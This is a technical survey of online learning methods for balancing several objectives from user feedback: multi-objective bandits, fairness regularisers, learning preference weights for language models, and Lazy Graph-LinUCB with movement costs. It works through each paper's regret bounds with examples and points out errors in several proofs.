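Many services already collect ratings, which can reveal the weights without separate questions. *Provably Efficient Multi-Objective Bandit Algorithms under Preference-Centric Customization* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2025) considers a bandit whose arms have a separate reward for each of D objectives. After each choice, the algorithm sees these rewards and an overall rating. For example, hotel guests might rate the price, the location and their stay as a whole. The overall rating is a weighted sum of the separate rewards, with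 weights that vary randomly around a stable average. If at least two arms are Pareto-optimal, any algorithm that ignores preferences has regret proportional to the number of rounds, T, for some users, because no single arm is best for every user.

The algorithm estimates the weights by regression and adds two optimistic margins, one for uncertainty about the arms and one for uncertainty about the weights. Reducing each kind of uncertainty can require different choices. Random changes in the weights affect the overall rating more when the separate rewards are high, so poor options can be more informative about preferences than good ones. The regression therefore gives less influence to observations with high rewards.

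Cao and colleagues summarise their regret bound as eventually growing like D√T, up to logarithms. But the theorem multiplies this term by the square root of a parameter that must be at least D, so the stated bound grows at least like D^1.5 · √T. The average regret per step still approaches zero as T grows. If users reveal their weights after every choice, the total regret grows only logarithmically with T.

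A system can also balance several objectives without asking anyone, if it can measure how far it misses each target. Zhou, Mareček and Shorten (2025), in *Online Learning with Multiple Fairness Regularizers via Graph-Structured Feedback*, build on the 2020 complaint model but use bandits instead of a Markov decision process. A fairness regulariser is a penalty for missing a fairness target. Their main example is a platform that sells advertising space to political parties and should give each party a certain share. In each round, the reward of an action is

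income − the sum of all penalties.

The platform does not know in advance how its actions affect income and penalties. It knows a graph that shows which actions affect which regularisers, and which other actions' rewards it will see after choosing a given action. If an arrow leads from "sell to party 1" to "sell to party 2", then when the platform sells to party 1, it also sees the reward that selling to party 2 would have brought.

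The algorithm keeps a weight for each action and usually chooses actions with probability proportional to their weights, with some exploration. After each round, it divides each observed reward by the probability of observing it, to compensate for actions it sees less often. It then multiplies the action's weight by e^(ηr), where r is the adjusted reward and η sets how fast the algorithm learns. With η = 1/15, a reward of 1.5 that the platform had a 50% chance of seeing counts as 3, and the action's weight rises by about 22% (ignoring a small correction term).

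These weights belong to actions, and every penalty in the formula has the same fixed coefficient, although the abstract presents the weighting of the fairness objectives as something the system must learn. If the designers expressed one target as a percentage instead of a fraction, its penalty would count a hundred times as much, and the algorithm would not correct this.

The theorem bounds the regret against the best single action at order √T when each choice reveals all rewards and √(|A| · T) when it reveals only its own, where |A| is the number of actions. With five parties, the second bound is larger by a factor of about 2.2. (The text describes the quantity that measures how much the graph reveals as larger for more informative graphs, but these two cases show the opposite.) In simulations of 30 to 80 rounds with real advertising revenues, the algorithm did better with such a graph than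 without one.

The best single action is a poor benchmark for fairness because it sells every advertisement to the same party. In Zhou and colleagues' two-round example with three parties, selling to a different party in each round gives a total reward of 0, while the best single action gives −5/3. They report −2/3 for the single action because they count its income as 2 instead of 1. They measure regret against the best changing sequence of actions in simulations but prove no bound on it.

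The theorem also does not cover the single action as the example evaluates it. The algorithm observes what each alternative would earn after the actual sales, whereas the example calculates what the alternative would have earned if the platform had chosen it from the start, which leads to different penalties.

### Language models

Developers often train language models on human comparisons of two responses, and usually combine several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, with weights they have chosen themselves. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, prove one of the strongest guarantees for learning these weights during training. In each round, the model produces two responses to a prompt. Each group of users names the objective on which the responses differ most, and says which response is better on that objective. A group is more likely to name objectives that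 it cares about. The probability that it names objective i is proportional to

exp(α_i · the difference between the two responses on objective i),

where α_i is the group's weight for that objective and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose the responses always differ by 2 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and a group names harmlessness 73% of the time. The odds are 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and their natural logarithm is about 1. This logarithm equals 2 · (α_1 − α_2), so the weights differ by 0.5. Since they sum to 1, they are 0.75 for harmlessness and 0.25 for helpfulness. Xiong and Singh call their estimate maximum likelihood, which sums the logarithms of the probabilities, but their printed formula sums the probabilities themselves. In this example, that formula would put all the weight on harmlessness.

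The algorithm uses the estimated weights to build a target set for each group, similar to those of Bhatia and colleagues. It then finds the direction from the model's average scores to the nearest acceptable point and trains the model in that direction in the next round. For example, if the target is at least 5 on both objectives and the averages are 6 and 3, the next round trains only on the second objective. Each round therefore needs only an ordinary weighted sum of the objectives, even if the target is meant to protect the worst-scoring objective. With several groups, the algorithm can aim for scores that every group accepts, or minimise a combined measure of the model's distance from each group's target.

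When the aim is scores that all groups accept, the gap between the resulting policy and the best one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. The constant grows with a power of e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model, so it can be very large. For β = 0.1, e^(1/β) is about 22,000. The proof also assumes that rewards are linear in known features of the responses, and that people choose which objective to name by the formula above. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence (2026)* notes that guarantees based on target sets generally do not carry over to deployed language models, whose training finds only approximate solutions to non-convex problems. Xiong and Singh's experiments use a version that is given the weights, so they do not test whether the system can learn them.

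*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests weight learning in practice but gives no regret bound. The researchers train one specialised model per objective, estimate a user's weights from comparisons, and average the models' parameters using those weights. The weights start out equal. After 100 comparisons by each simulated user, the personalised model beat the equally weighted one in 91.7% of decided cases for radiology summaries, 77.1% for image captions and 64.3% for stories.

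The radiology task has 29 objectives whose weights add up to 1, so the weights can vary in 28 independent directions. Ten comparisons can provide direct information about at most ten of these, and for the rest the estimate relies on the initial assumption of equal weights. When Shen and colleagues simulated users who follow their model, the 90% intervals contained the true weights about 89% of the time after ten comparisons. Intervals this accurate can still be too wide to settle a tradeoff.

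### Questions or complaints

Asking users which problem bothers them more can correct the bias towards those who complain most. Complaints led the recipe service to favour diversity, although three quarters of its 4,000 dissatisfied users cared about relevance. If it asks 400 of them at random and all of them answer, about 300 will say relevance, and the share will typically be within 2 or 3 percentage points of the true 75%. But if people answer a survey as selectively as they complain, even asking all 4,000 will produce the same bias.

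Questions can also cover settings that the service has never tried, whereas complaints concern only the current one. But people then have to judge a setting from a description or a short sample. Someone may approve of more variety in a comparison and then be annoyed by it after a week of unfamiliar recipes, an annoyance that only later feedback will reveal.

Most of these methods also assume stable preferences over a known list of objectives. Shao and colleagues assume fixed weights, and Cao and colleagues allow only random variation around a fixed average. If users' priorities change, the service has to ask them again. Users can complain about a new problem even if nobody thought to ask about it. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems (2026)* relaxes part of this assumption by learning the objectives from comparisons of trajectories, but it does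 not learn how much each one matters.

Individual weights are most useful where a service can treat each user differently. A recommender can favour variety for one person and relevance for another, but a court cannot let each defendant choose the error rates of a risk score. Where one setting applies to everyone, somebody still has to decide how to combine people's weights.

Designers could combine comparisons with complaints in the complaint model, which needs a common unit for complaints about different criteria. They could ask a random sample of users how many overly spicy recipes would be as bad as one age-inappropriate recipe, instead of guessing the ratio. Shao and colleagues find this kind of ratio by binary search, which takes only a few questions per criterion. Complaints, corrected for reporting rates, would then show how often each problem occurs.

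## Continuous settings in place of fixed and unfixed, 2026

A service can know how much users care about diversity without knowing how much of it to provide. The 2020 model has only two options for each criterion, fixed or unfixed. In August 2026, Cortes and colleagues published *Beyond Binary*, which replaces these options with a setting between 0 and 1. A setting can be the share of unfamiliar recipes on a page, a limit on loading time, or the largest permitted gap between two groups' true positive rates. They argue that a system behaves quite differently with a permitted gap of 0.05 than with one of 0.10, and that designers have to learn from feedback after launch which is better.

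### Settings, local losses and movement

The state of a system with k criteria is now a list of settings s = (s_1, …, s_k), one per criterion. In each step the system can deploy any such list, and it then observes the complaint loss of every criterion separately. A dependency graph joins two criteria if the setting of one affects the complaints about the other. Let N(i) contain criterion i and its neighbours. The expected loss of criterion i is

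μ_i(s) = θ_i · φ_i(s),

where φ_i(s) is a list of d_i features, which the designers calculate from the settings in N(i), and θ_i is a list of d_i unknown coefficients. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products.

In one of the paper's examples, the features are the number 1, s_i, the square of s_i and, for each neighbour j, s_j and the product s_i·s_j. A criterion with three neighbours has nine features. The loss is linear in the unknown coefficients, as the algorithm requires, but it can be curved in the settings. If every setting is 0 or 1, s_i² equals s_i, and a criterion with ten neighbours has 22 distinct features. These correspond to the 22 numbers that describe a criterion in the 2020 model when it forms a pair with each of its ten partners.

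Changing the settings has a movement cost, which is λ times the total distance by which they move. Let L(s) be the sum of all the expected losses and s* the settings with the smallest L. The regret is the sum over all steps t of

L(s_t) − L(s*) + λ · (|s_{t,1} − s_{t−1,1}| + … + |s_{t,k} − s_{t−1,k}|).

In the recipe service, let x be the share of unfamiliar recipes. Suppose the relevance loss is 1 + 3x² and the diversity loss is 3 − 2x. These are 1 and 3 at x = 0, and 4 and 1 at x = 1, as in the earlier example with fixed and unfixed criteria. The total loss, 4 − 2x + 3x², is 4 at x = 0 and 5 at x = 1, but only 3.67 at x = 1/3. If λ is 10, moving from 0 to 1/3 incurs a one-time penalty of 3.33 and reduces the daily loss by 0.33, which offsets the penalty in ten days.

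This happens only if the features are curved. If every loss is linear in the settings, the total is lowest where each setting is 0 or 1, so the continuous model adds nothing to the binary one.

### What the new model gives up

The new model allows every combination of settings, whereas the 2020 model did not let a system satisfy two conflicting criteria at once. An edge in the dependency graph now means only that one setting affects the complaints about another criterion, possibly for the better, although Cortes and colleagues write that the graph encodes incompatibilities. A conflict can still appear as a penalty if the product s_i·s_j has a positive coefficient in the losses, and the service then learns the size of that penalty from complaints. This suits relevance and diversity, which conflict only partly. It suits calibration and equal error rates less well, because designers can request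 a gap of zero in every measure although no classifier can provide it.

Cortes and colleagues defend direct control with the example of an engineer who sets a threshold to 0.7, which leaves only the users' response uncertain. This is true of a decision threshold but not of a permitted gap, because training may fail to find a classifier that stays within the gap. The complaints then depend on the classifier that training did produce, and so possibly on settings far away in the graph. Designers can avoid this by excluding impossible combinations from the algorithm's search. The main regret proof still holds, since it only requires the search to include s*.

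The cost model is also less detailed than before. Each criterion used to have its own fixing cost, and unfixing had no cost. Now a single λ applies to every setting in both directions. A change of 0.01 costs a hundredth as much as a change of 1, although retraining a model may cost the same for both.

Finding the best settings is no easier than finding the best state was. Take any graph and give criterion i the loss 1 − s_i plus half of s_i·s_j for each neighbour j. The total is

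k − (the sum of all s_i) + (the sum of s_i·s_j over all edges).

The total is linear in each setting, so some optimal solution uses only zeros and ones. If two neighbours are both at 1, lowering one of them to 0 adds 1 to the total and removes at least 1, so the total does not increase. The minimum is therefore k minus the size of the largest independent set, which is NP-hard to find. The new algorithm still needs an optimisation oracle.

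### Linear bandits and the confidence ellipsoid

In a linear bandit, each option has a list of features x, and its expected loss is θ · x for an unknown θ. All options share the same θ, so the player learns about untried options from the ones it tries. The 2026 algorithm builds on the standard analysis in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011).

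They estimate θ by ridge regression, which looks for the coefficients that minimise the squared prediction errors plus ρ times the squared length of θ. The penalty ρ keeps the estimate stable while there is little data. The matrix

V = ρI + (the sum of x·xᵀ over all past observations)

records how much data the player has in each direction. Write θ̂ for the estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true θ satisfies

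(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ V (θ̂ − θ) ≤ β²

at all times. The coefficients that satisfy this form an ellipsoid around θ̂, narrow in directions with plenty of data and wide in the others. The radius β grows only about as fast as √(d · log t) for d features after t steps. For an option with features x, the predicted loss is wrong by at most β · w(x), where the width w(x) is √(xᵀV⁻¹x).

Suppose the features are 1 and x, where x is the share of unfamiliar recipes, and ρ = 1. After 99 days at x = 0, V is a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1. The width is 0.1 at x = 0 and about 1 at x = 1, which the service has never tried. One day at x = 1 reduces the width there to 0.71.

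The determinant of V summarises this in one number, since the ellipsoid's volume is proportional to β^d divided by the square root of the determinant. In the example, the determinant is 100 after the 99 days. The day at x = 1 raises it to 201, whereas another day at x = 0 would raise it only to 101.

### Lazy Graph-LinUCB

The main algorithm of Cortes and colleagues, Lazy Graph-LinUCB, works as follows:

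1. For each criterion i, keep a separate estimate θ̂_i and matrix V_i, and update them after every step.
2. Leave the deployed settings alone until the determinant of some V_i is more than twice what it was at the last update.
3. Then ask the oracle for the settings with the lowest score, deploy them, and record the determinants of all criteria for the next comparison.

The score of s is the sum over all criteria of

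θ̂_i · φ_i(s) − β_i · w_i(s),

which is an optimistic estimate of the total loss, like the estimates in the 2020 algorithm. Without step 2, the settings with the lowest score could change after every observation, and the movement cost could grow in proportion to T. With it, the service in the example would need 101 further days at x = 0 before it looked for new settings, but only one day at x = 1.

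This rule extends the 2020 rule for ending episodes. Suppose a criterion has only two features, one equal to 1 when it is fixed and the other equal to 1 when it is unfixed. The diagonal entries of V_i are then the number of steps in each condition plus ρ, and the determinant doubles when one of them doubles.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues introduced the determinant rule to save computing time. In their experiment, it cut computation by a factor of about 350 with similar regret. *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design* (2020) and *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* (2026) both use it to limit how often a policy changes. Cortes and colleagues call such triggers a standard tool and present the graph-based version as their own contribution.

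### How many changes, and how much regret

The determinant of V_i starts at ρ^{d_i}. If no list of features is longer than 1 as a vector, the determinant is at most (ρ + T/d_i)^{d_i} after T steps. Each change that criterion i triggers requires a doubling, so criterion i triggers at most

d_i · log₂(1 + T/(d_i·ρ))

changes. For 20 criteria with nine features each, a million steps and ρ = 1, this comes to about 151 per criterion, or 3,000 in total. Each change moves k settings by at most 1 each, so the movement cost is at most 20λ · 3,000 = 60,000λ. The bound counts changes rather than distances, so it also works for a service that pays a fixed price for every change.

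The rest of the regret comes from deploying suboptimal settings. The optimism argument from 2020 bounds the excess loss in a step by twice the sum of β_i · w_i(s_t) over all criteria. The widths w_i(s_t) are out of date because they come from the matrices at the last update, so the proof has to show that this has little effect on the bound.

Between two updates the settings and features stay the same, so after n steps with width w, the determinant has grown by a factor of 1 + n·w². The period ends once the determinant has more than doubled, and a single step can at most double it when ρ is at least 1, so this factor is at most 4. The squares of the outdated widths therefore add up to at most 3 in each period.

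To sum over all periods, the paper counts only the M_i updates that criterion i triggered and obtains a total width of √(3·M_i·T). But every update starts a new period for all criteria, so one triggered by latency also adds outdated widths for fairness. The proof would have to count all the updates, which multiplies the bound by about √k.

Adding up logarithms of determinants avoids this. If S is the sum of squared widths in a period, then S ≤ 2.17 · log(1 + S), since S is at most 3. The logarithm on the right is the amount by which the logarithm of criterion i's determinant grew during that period. Over all periods these amounts add up to the total growth, however many updates there were and whichever criteria triggered them. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the widths of criterion i then sum to at most

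√(2.17 · T · d_i · log(1 + T/(d_i·ρ))).

In the example with 20 criteria, this is about 15,000. The paper's formula gives 21,000, or 95,000 with the updates counted correctly. *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* has another repair in its appendix, a lemma showing that an outdated squared width is at most the current one multiplied by the factor by which the determinant has grown.

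Since β_i is of order √d_i, each criterion adds about d_i·√T to the regret. The published theorem therefore holds, and the total is of order

√T · (d_1 + … + d_k) + λ · k² · d_max · log T,

up to logarithmic factors, where d_max is the largest d_i. As with other stochastic losses, the price of changes affects only a term that grows logarithmically.

No algorithm can improve the first term by more than logarithmic factors in every case. Cortes and colleagues prove this with the argument given earlier for independent criteria, except that each criterion is now a linear bandit whose worst-case regret is at least of order d_i·√T. The argument does not cover graphs in which many criteria depend on the same settings.

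The optimistic algorithm of 2020 treats the 2^(p+1) configurations of a criterion with p compatible partners as unrelated, so its regret per criterion is of order √(2^(p+1) · T). With pairwise features and settings of 0 or 1, the new method's regret per criterion is of order (2 + 2p) · √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two bounds are equal at seven partners. The old bound is smaller with three partners (4√T against 8√T), and the new one is smaller with ten (22√T against 45√T).

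Observing each criterion separately also helps, because a service that saw only the total loss would face the noise of all k criteria at once, which would raise the regret by a factor of √k. Cortes and colleagues name stability as a further advantage over treating everything as one large bandit, because changes stay within local neighbourhoods. The algorithm above does not keep changes local, since it can move every setting at each update.

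### Changing only the neighbourhood

The asynchronous variant does keep changes local. Each criterion compares its determinant with the value at its own last update. When criterion i triggers, the algorithm re-chooses only the settings in N(i) and holds the others constant. If several criteria trigger in the same step, it re-chooses all their neighbourhoods together. A change then moves at most Δ settings, where Δ is the size of the largest neighbourhood, and the movement term falls from λ·k²·d_max·log T to

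λ · Δ · k · d_max · log T.

With 20 criteria that each have three neighbours, Δ is 4, so the bound on movement falls from 60,000λ to 12,000λ. The bound on the rest of the regret stays the same.

This requires assuming that local changes lead to the settings with the lowest score overall. Cortes and colleagues justify the assumption by convexity. They write that the ridge penalty adds ρ‖s‖²/2 to the score, so a large enough ρ makes the score strongly convex, and a strongly convex function has no false minima where local changes could get stuck.

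The ridge penalty does not do this. It acts on the coefficients θ during estimation, and the score contains no corresponding penalty on s. A larger ρ changes the estimates and the widths, but it adds no curvature in the settings. If the features are linear in the settings, the score is a linear function minus a norm. Norms are convex, so the score is concave, which is the opposite of what the argument requires. The paper also states that the margins have no curvature for the quadratic features described above. But for a single setting with features 1, s and s², and no data yet, the width is √((1 + s² + s⁴)/ρ), whose second derivative at s = 0 is 1/√ρ.

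A search that makes only local changes can get stuck. Suppose four criteria form a chain, in which the loss of the first depends on settings 1 and 2, that of the second on 2 and 3, that of the third on 3 and 4, and that of the fourth on setting 4 alone. The service has spent most of its time at (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), so it has little data on what happens when adjacent settings are equal. Let each adjacent pair add a margin of 0.6 if both settings are 0 or both are 1, and almost none if they add up to 1. The estimated total loss is 4.0 when every setting is 0, and falls by 0.1 for each setting raised to 1.

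| Settings | Estimated loss | Sum of margins | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 3.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | 3.7 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The best choice is to raise all four settings. But a neighbourhood in this chain has at most three members, and from (0, 0, 0, 0) any change to three or fewer adjacent settings makes the score worse. The algorithm stays there unless criteria near both ends of the chain trigger in the same step.

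As data accumulates, the widths shrink, so the margins shrink too and the score approaches the estimated loss. (The paper attributes this to a shrinking β, but β grows slowly.) The score can then become convex if the complaint losses are convex. Designers cannot make those losses convex by choosing ρ, and a product such as s_i·s_j is not convex by itself. Even with a convex score, local changes usually have to go around the graph many times to reach the minimum, and this algorithm makes only a logarithmic number of them.

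The guarantee holds without an assumption that the paper does not justify when the graph consists of separate groups in which every criterion is a neighbour of every other. In such graphs, a local update re-chooses a whole group at once, and no setting outside the group affects its losses. For other graphs, the theorem depends on that assumption.

### Unknown graphs and shared coefficients

Designers who are unsure which criteria affect one another can include extra edges. The model still fits the true losses, with coefficients of zero for the extra features, so the regret bound holds with the larger feature counts. For 20 criteria with quadratic features, joining every pair raises the number of features per criterion from nine to 41 and makes the bound's main term about 4.6 times as large. Leaving out a real edge is worse, because the estimates can then stay wrong however much data arrives.

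The adaptive variant starts with every edge and removes the unnecessary ones after a warm-up. It assumes that every real effect has a coefficient of at least γ in absolute value. It also assumes that the settings during the warm-up vary enough for the data in every direction to grow by at least κ per step. After τ steps, each coefficient is then off by at most β/√(κτ). With

τ = 16β²/(κγ²)

this error is γ/4. An estimated coefficient is therefore at least 3γ/4 in size if the effect is real and at most γ/4 if it is not, and a cut-off at γ/2 separates the two without mistakes. The rest of the run has the regret of the true graph.

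The warm-up is long when effects are weak, because halving γ quadruples its length. Cortes and colleagues advise keeping the extra edges if γ is below about T^(−1/4), which is 0.03 for a million steps.

Cortes and colleagues' bound for this variant also leaves out the cost of moving the settings during the warm-up. They suggest varying the settings at random to make the data diverse. If a service draws 20 settings at random in every step, each moves by 1/3 on average, which adds 6.7λ per step. Ten thousand such steps add 67,000λ, more than the bound on the cost of all Lazy Graph-LinUCB's changes in a million steps. The service would move its settings less if it chose a few dozen random lists of settings and kept each for a long time, much as explore-then-commit does with its cover. They present the variant as proof that designers need not know the graph beforehand, not as a finished method,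 and did not test it.

The third variant pools data between criteria. It assumes that the losses are sums of contributions from groups of mutually adjacent criteria, and that the members of a group share its coefficients, as in the correlation sets of the 2020 model. The algorithm estimates all d_eff coefficients together and chooses the settings again each time the determinant of the joint matrix doubles. The main term of its regret is of order d_eff · √(k·T).

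If 20 criteria form one group with nine shared coefficients, every step provides 20 observations of the same nine numbers. The main term of the joint bound is then 9 · √20 · √T, or about 40√T, compared with 180√T for separate estimates. But if the criteria are unrelated and have nine coefficients each, d_eff is 180 and the joint bound is about 805√T, while separate estimates still give 180√T. Joint estimation therefore has the better guarantee only if d_eff is less than the sum of the d_i divided by √k.

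### The experiments

Cortes and colleagues first compared Lazy Graph-LinUCB with ordinary LinUCB, which chooses the settings again at every step, on a single problem with two features. In 100 runs of 300 steps each, the movement cost per run averaged about 8 for the lazy algorithm and 22 for the ordinary one. Their other losses did not differ significantly. The lazy algorithm made most of its changes in roughly the first 20 steps, when a few observations are enough to double a determinant.

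They then simulated ten separate components with two features each and a different ridge penalty for each component, so that some determinants doubled sooner than others. Joint updates changed every component 41 times, for a total of 410 changes. Asynchronous updates changed each component 11 to 15 times, for a total of 131.

The components do not affect one another, so local updates are exact and the experiment does not test the convexity assumption. The experiment also counts changes, not the distances in the movement cost. Whether the asynchronous version's 131 changes are better than the joint version's 410 depends on what a change costs. The joint version altered the system on 41 occasions, and the asynchronous version on up to 131. If each release of new settings has a fixed cost, regardless of how many changes it contains, the joint version may have the lower total cost.

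The third experiment uses real data, the Adult census dataset from the 2024 experiment. A logistic regression estimates each person's probability of being a high earner, and the algorithm has to choose the decision threshold, the probability above which the system applies that label. The loss is

error rate + |true positive rate for men − true positive rate for women|,

with some random noise added. The features are 1, the threshold and its square. Both algorithms began at a threshold of 0.2 and ended near 0.9. Averaged over ten runs, the movement cost was 2.5 for the lazy algorithm and 14.0 for the ordinary one. The direct route from 0.2 to 0.9 is 0.7 long, so at a price of 1 per unit the lazy algorithm moved between three and four times as far as necessary, and the ordinary one 20 times.

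Cortes and colleagues call the area around 0.9 "the fair region". At that threshold, the system labels people as high earners only if it gives them a probability of at least 90%, which applies to very few. It misses most actual high earners of both sexes, so both true positive rates are low and the gap between them must be small. At a threshold of 1, the system labels nobody as a high earner, the gap is zero, and the error rate equals the share of high earners, about 24%. The gap is also zero at a threshold of 0, where the system labels everyone as a high earner, but the error rate is then about 76%. The loss is lower at the high end because high earners are a minority.

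Suppose a threshold of 0.5 gives an error rate of 15% and a gap of 10 percentage points, for a loss of 0.25. A system that recognises no high earners at all would have a lower loss, 0.24. If these labels decided who is offered a loan, that system would achieve equality by refusing everyone. Awasthi and colleagues warned in 2020 that group measures of fairness sometimes admit trivial solutions with clearly undesirable properties. Publishing the two true positive rates at 0.9 would show how close the result comes to recognising no one. Separate thresholds for men and women could close the gap without making both rates so low, and would give the algorithm two settings to learn instead of one.

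The experiment shows that the lazy rule moves less on a real loss curve, even though the theory requires an exactly quadratic one. It does not show feedback setting a tradeoff, because the designers weighted the error rate and the gap equally in advance and no complaints entered the loss. In a real service, high earners whom the system fails to recognise might complain, and their complaints would count against a threshold of 0.9.

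Cortes and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments except this single-setting task are synthetic, and they leave tests on real systems with many criteria to future work. They also note that the score is hard to minimise. It is not convex in general, and even approximate methods can take a lot of computation in dense graphs, although the lazy rule keeps the number of searches small. They concede that the large ρ they recommend for the asynchronous variant reduces exploration. Their method for learning the graph assumes that the dependencies never change. If the dependencies drift, they write, the estimates would have to be based on only a recent window of data or give older observations less weight.

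## Changing feedback and a limited number of changes, 2026

The guarantees for stochastic losses no longer hold if users' average reactions change. In a real service, people join and leave and tastes shift, so the best settings in March may be poor by September. The guarantees designers can then give depend on the benchmark and on how often they may change the system. Changes are limited because every release needs testing and unsettles some users.

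### Low regret and a low competitive ratio together

Andrew and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always combine vanishing regret with a constant competitive ratio, even with only one setting and linear losses.

In a simplified version of the proof, x is the share of unfamiliar recipes, and changing x incurs a movement cost of 1 per unit of distance. On odd days users complain only about unfamiliar recipes, with a loss of 10x. On even days they complain only about familiar ones, with a loss of 10(1 − x). Any fixed x gives an average loss of 5 a day, while setting x to 0 on odd days and 1 on even days avoids all complaints for a movement cost of 1 a day.

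Regret traditionally assumes that the service chooses its setting before the day's complaints arrive, whereas the competitive ratio, as in metrical task systems, assumes that it sees the day's losses and then moves. If one series of settings has to do well by both measures, the setting for day 8 is evaluated on day 8's losses for the regret and on day 7's losses for the ratio. These two losses add up to 10 for any setting, so a series that averages L a day in the regret averages 10 − L in the ratio. Vanishing regret requires L to be at most about 5, which makes the other average at least about 5, compared with an optimum of 1. With losses of 100x and 100(1 − x), the ratio is at least 50. Even an algorithm given the whole sequence in advance could not avoid this.

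If both measures require the service to choose before the complaints arrive, the ratio alone causes the difficulty. An adversary can always complain about the side the service currently favours. With losses of slope a, the service then loses at least a/2 per day, while someone who knows the sequence never needs to lose more than 1 per day from moving.

Both arguments need steeper losses to exclude higher ratios. Andrew and colleagues also state a version without this limitation, in which the service sees the losses first under both measures and the slope is only half the movement cost. That version cannot be right, because it contradicts a theorem by Daniely and Mansour. They show how to modify any algorithm for a metrical task system with finitely many states so that it has vanishing regret and keeps its competitive ratio. With linear losses, the loss at a setting of 0.3 equals the expected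 loss from choosing 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so the problem is a task system with two states, for which a ratio of 3 is possible. The faulty proof divides time into segments and considers only solutions whose regret is non-negative in each. But a service that sees the losses first can beat every fixed setting in some segments and so offset its regret in others.

The same method also helps a service that must choose its setting before seeing the day's complaints. If it follows the 3-competitive algorithm one day late, its ratio rises to at most 3(1 + a), which is 33 for the slope of 10 above. Combining this delayed algorithm with the fixed settings also gives vanishing regret. A bounded ratio and vanishing regret are therefore compatible as long as one day's complaints cannot be arbitrarily large compared with the cost of a change.

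For a single setting and losses of any slope, Andrew and colleagues offer a compromise called Randomly Biased Greedy. For each value x of the setting, it calculates the lowest total cost of any past sequence of values ending at x, with movement costs multiplied by θ. It then adds a random bias towards one end, drawn once at the start, and moves to the x with the lowest sum. A larger θ makes it move less. Its competitive ratio is 1 + θ and its regret is of order T/θ, for θ up to √T. Over a million steps, increasing θ from 100 to 1,000 raises the ratio from 101 to 1,001 and reduces the regret from order 10,000 to order 1,000.

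*Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that gets much closer to both goals when the service sees the losses before it moves. The method runs two algorithms side by side, one with a good competitive ratio and one with low regret, and deploys a weighted average of their settings. The weight depends on which has recently done better. If their costs in the current step differ by at least 2D, where D is the largest distance between two settings, the method deploys only the better one. For convex losses of any steepness, its total cost over T steps exceeds that of the competitive algorithm by at most 2D and that of the low-regret algorithm by at most 16D√(T log T) + 6D. With D = 1 and a million steps, these bounds are 2 and about 59,500 respectively, and the second is about 0.06 per step.

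### Randomized Lazy OGD

Most services see complaints only after choosing their settings. Cortes and colleagues consider this case in the adversarial part of their August 2026 paper. The losses can be any convex functions of the settings, in any order, as long as their slope never exceeds G. The benchmark is the best fixed list of settings, and the service may change its settings an average of M times over T steps.

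Their algorithm builds on online gradient descent (OGD), which after each step moves the settings a little in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss. Randomized Lazy OGD does this to a private copy of the settings, w, and only occasionally deploys that copy:

1. Deploy the settings s_t and observe the gradient g_t, which shows how the loss would have responded to a small change in each setting.
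2. Replace w_t by w_t − η·g_t, where η is a small number. If the result is outside the permitted range, use the nearest permitted point.
3. With probability M/T, deploy the new w. Otherwise keep s_t.

To bound the regret, let s* be the best fixed settings. Because the loss is convex, the excess loss in step t is at most

g_t · (s_t − s*) = g_t · (s_t − w_t) + g_t · (w_t − s*).

The last term is the regret of ordinary gradient descent, which adds up to at most D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2. The term with s_t − w_t arises because the deployed settings are out of date. The private copy moves by at most ηG per step, and on average about T/M steps have passed since the last release. The distance between s_t and w_t therefore averages at most ηGT/M, which adds up to ηG²T²/M in total. A large η makes this term worse, while a small η makes D²/(2η) worse. The two are equal at

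η = (D/(GT)) · √(M/2),

and together they are then √2 · DGT/√M. The remaining term, ηG²T/2, is smaller. Each release moves the settings by at most D, so with a movement cost of λ per unit of distance the published bound is

λDM + O(DGT/√M).

The table shows the terms for one setting over a million steps, with D, G and λ all equal to 1. The last column contains a tighter bound on the movement cost.

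| Budget M | Average steps between changes | Excess complaint loss, √2 · DGT/√M | Published movement term, λDM | Tighter movement term, λD√(M/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (√T) | 1,000 | 44,700 | 1,000 | 22 |
| 10,000 (T^(2/3)) | 100 | 14,100 | 10,000 | 71 |
| 1,000,000 (T) | 1 | 1,400 | 1,000,000 | 707 |

The published bound is of order T^(3/4) with a budget of √T changes, and of order T^(2/3) with a budget of T^(2/3). Cortes and colleagues call T^(2/3) the optimal budget because with more changes the movement term exceeds the complaint term. But the movement term is calculated as if every release moved the setting across its full range. The deployed setting cannot travel further than the private copy, whose whole path is at most ηGT = D√(M/2) long. (For k settings, the sum of their individual movements can be √k times as large.) With this limit on movement, the total bound keeps falling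 as the number of changes grows, and reaches order √T with a change at every step. Andrew and colleagues had already proved that ordinary gradient descent has regret of this order with movement costs included.

The published term is appropriate if each release incurs a fixed loss, however small the change. In that case, a budget of T^(2/3) balances the two losses.

This guarantee would hold without the randomness in step 3. If the service released the private copy exactly every T/M steps, it would never exceed its budget, and the deployed settings would be half as out of date on average. With a suitable η, the main term would fall from √2 · DGT/√M to DGT/√M. With random releases and a budget of 1,000, about one wait in twenty lasts longer than 3,000 steps, regardless of the feedback users give during that time.

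Cortes and colleagues call their problem "full information" because the algorithm sees both the loss and how it depends on the settings. Ordinary complaints do not reveal that dependence. A service could estimate the gradient by showing slightly different settings to small random groups of users, but with twenty settings it would need many groups, and those users' settings would change more often than the budget suggests.

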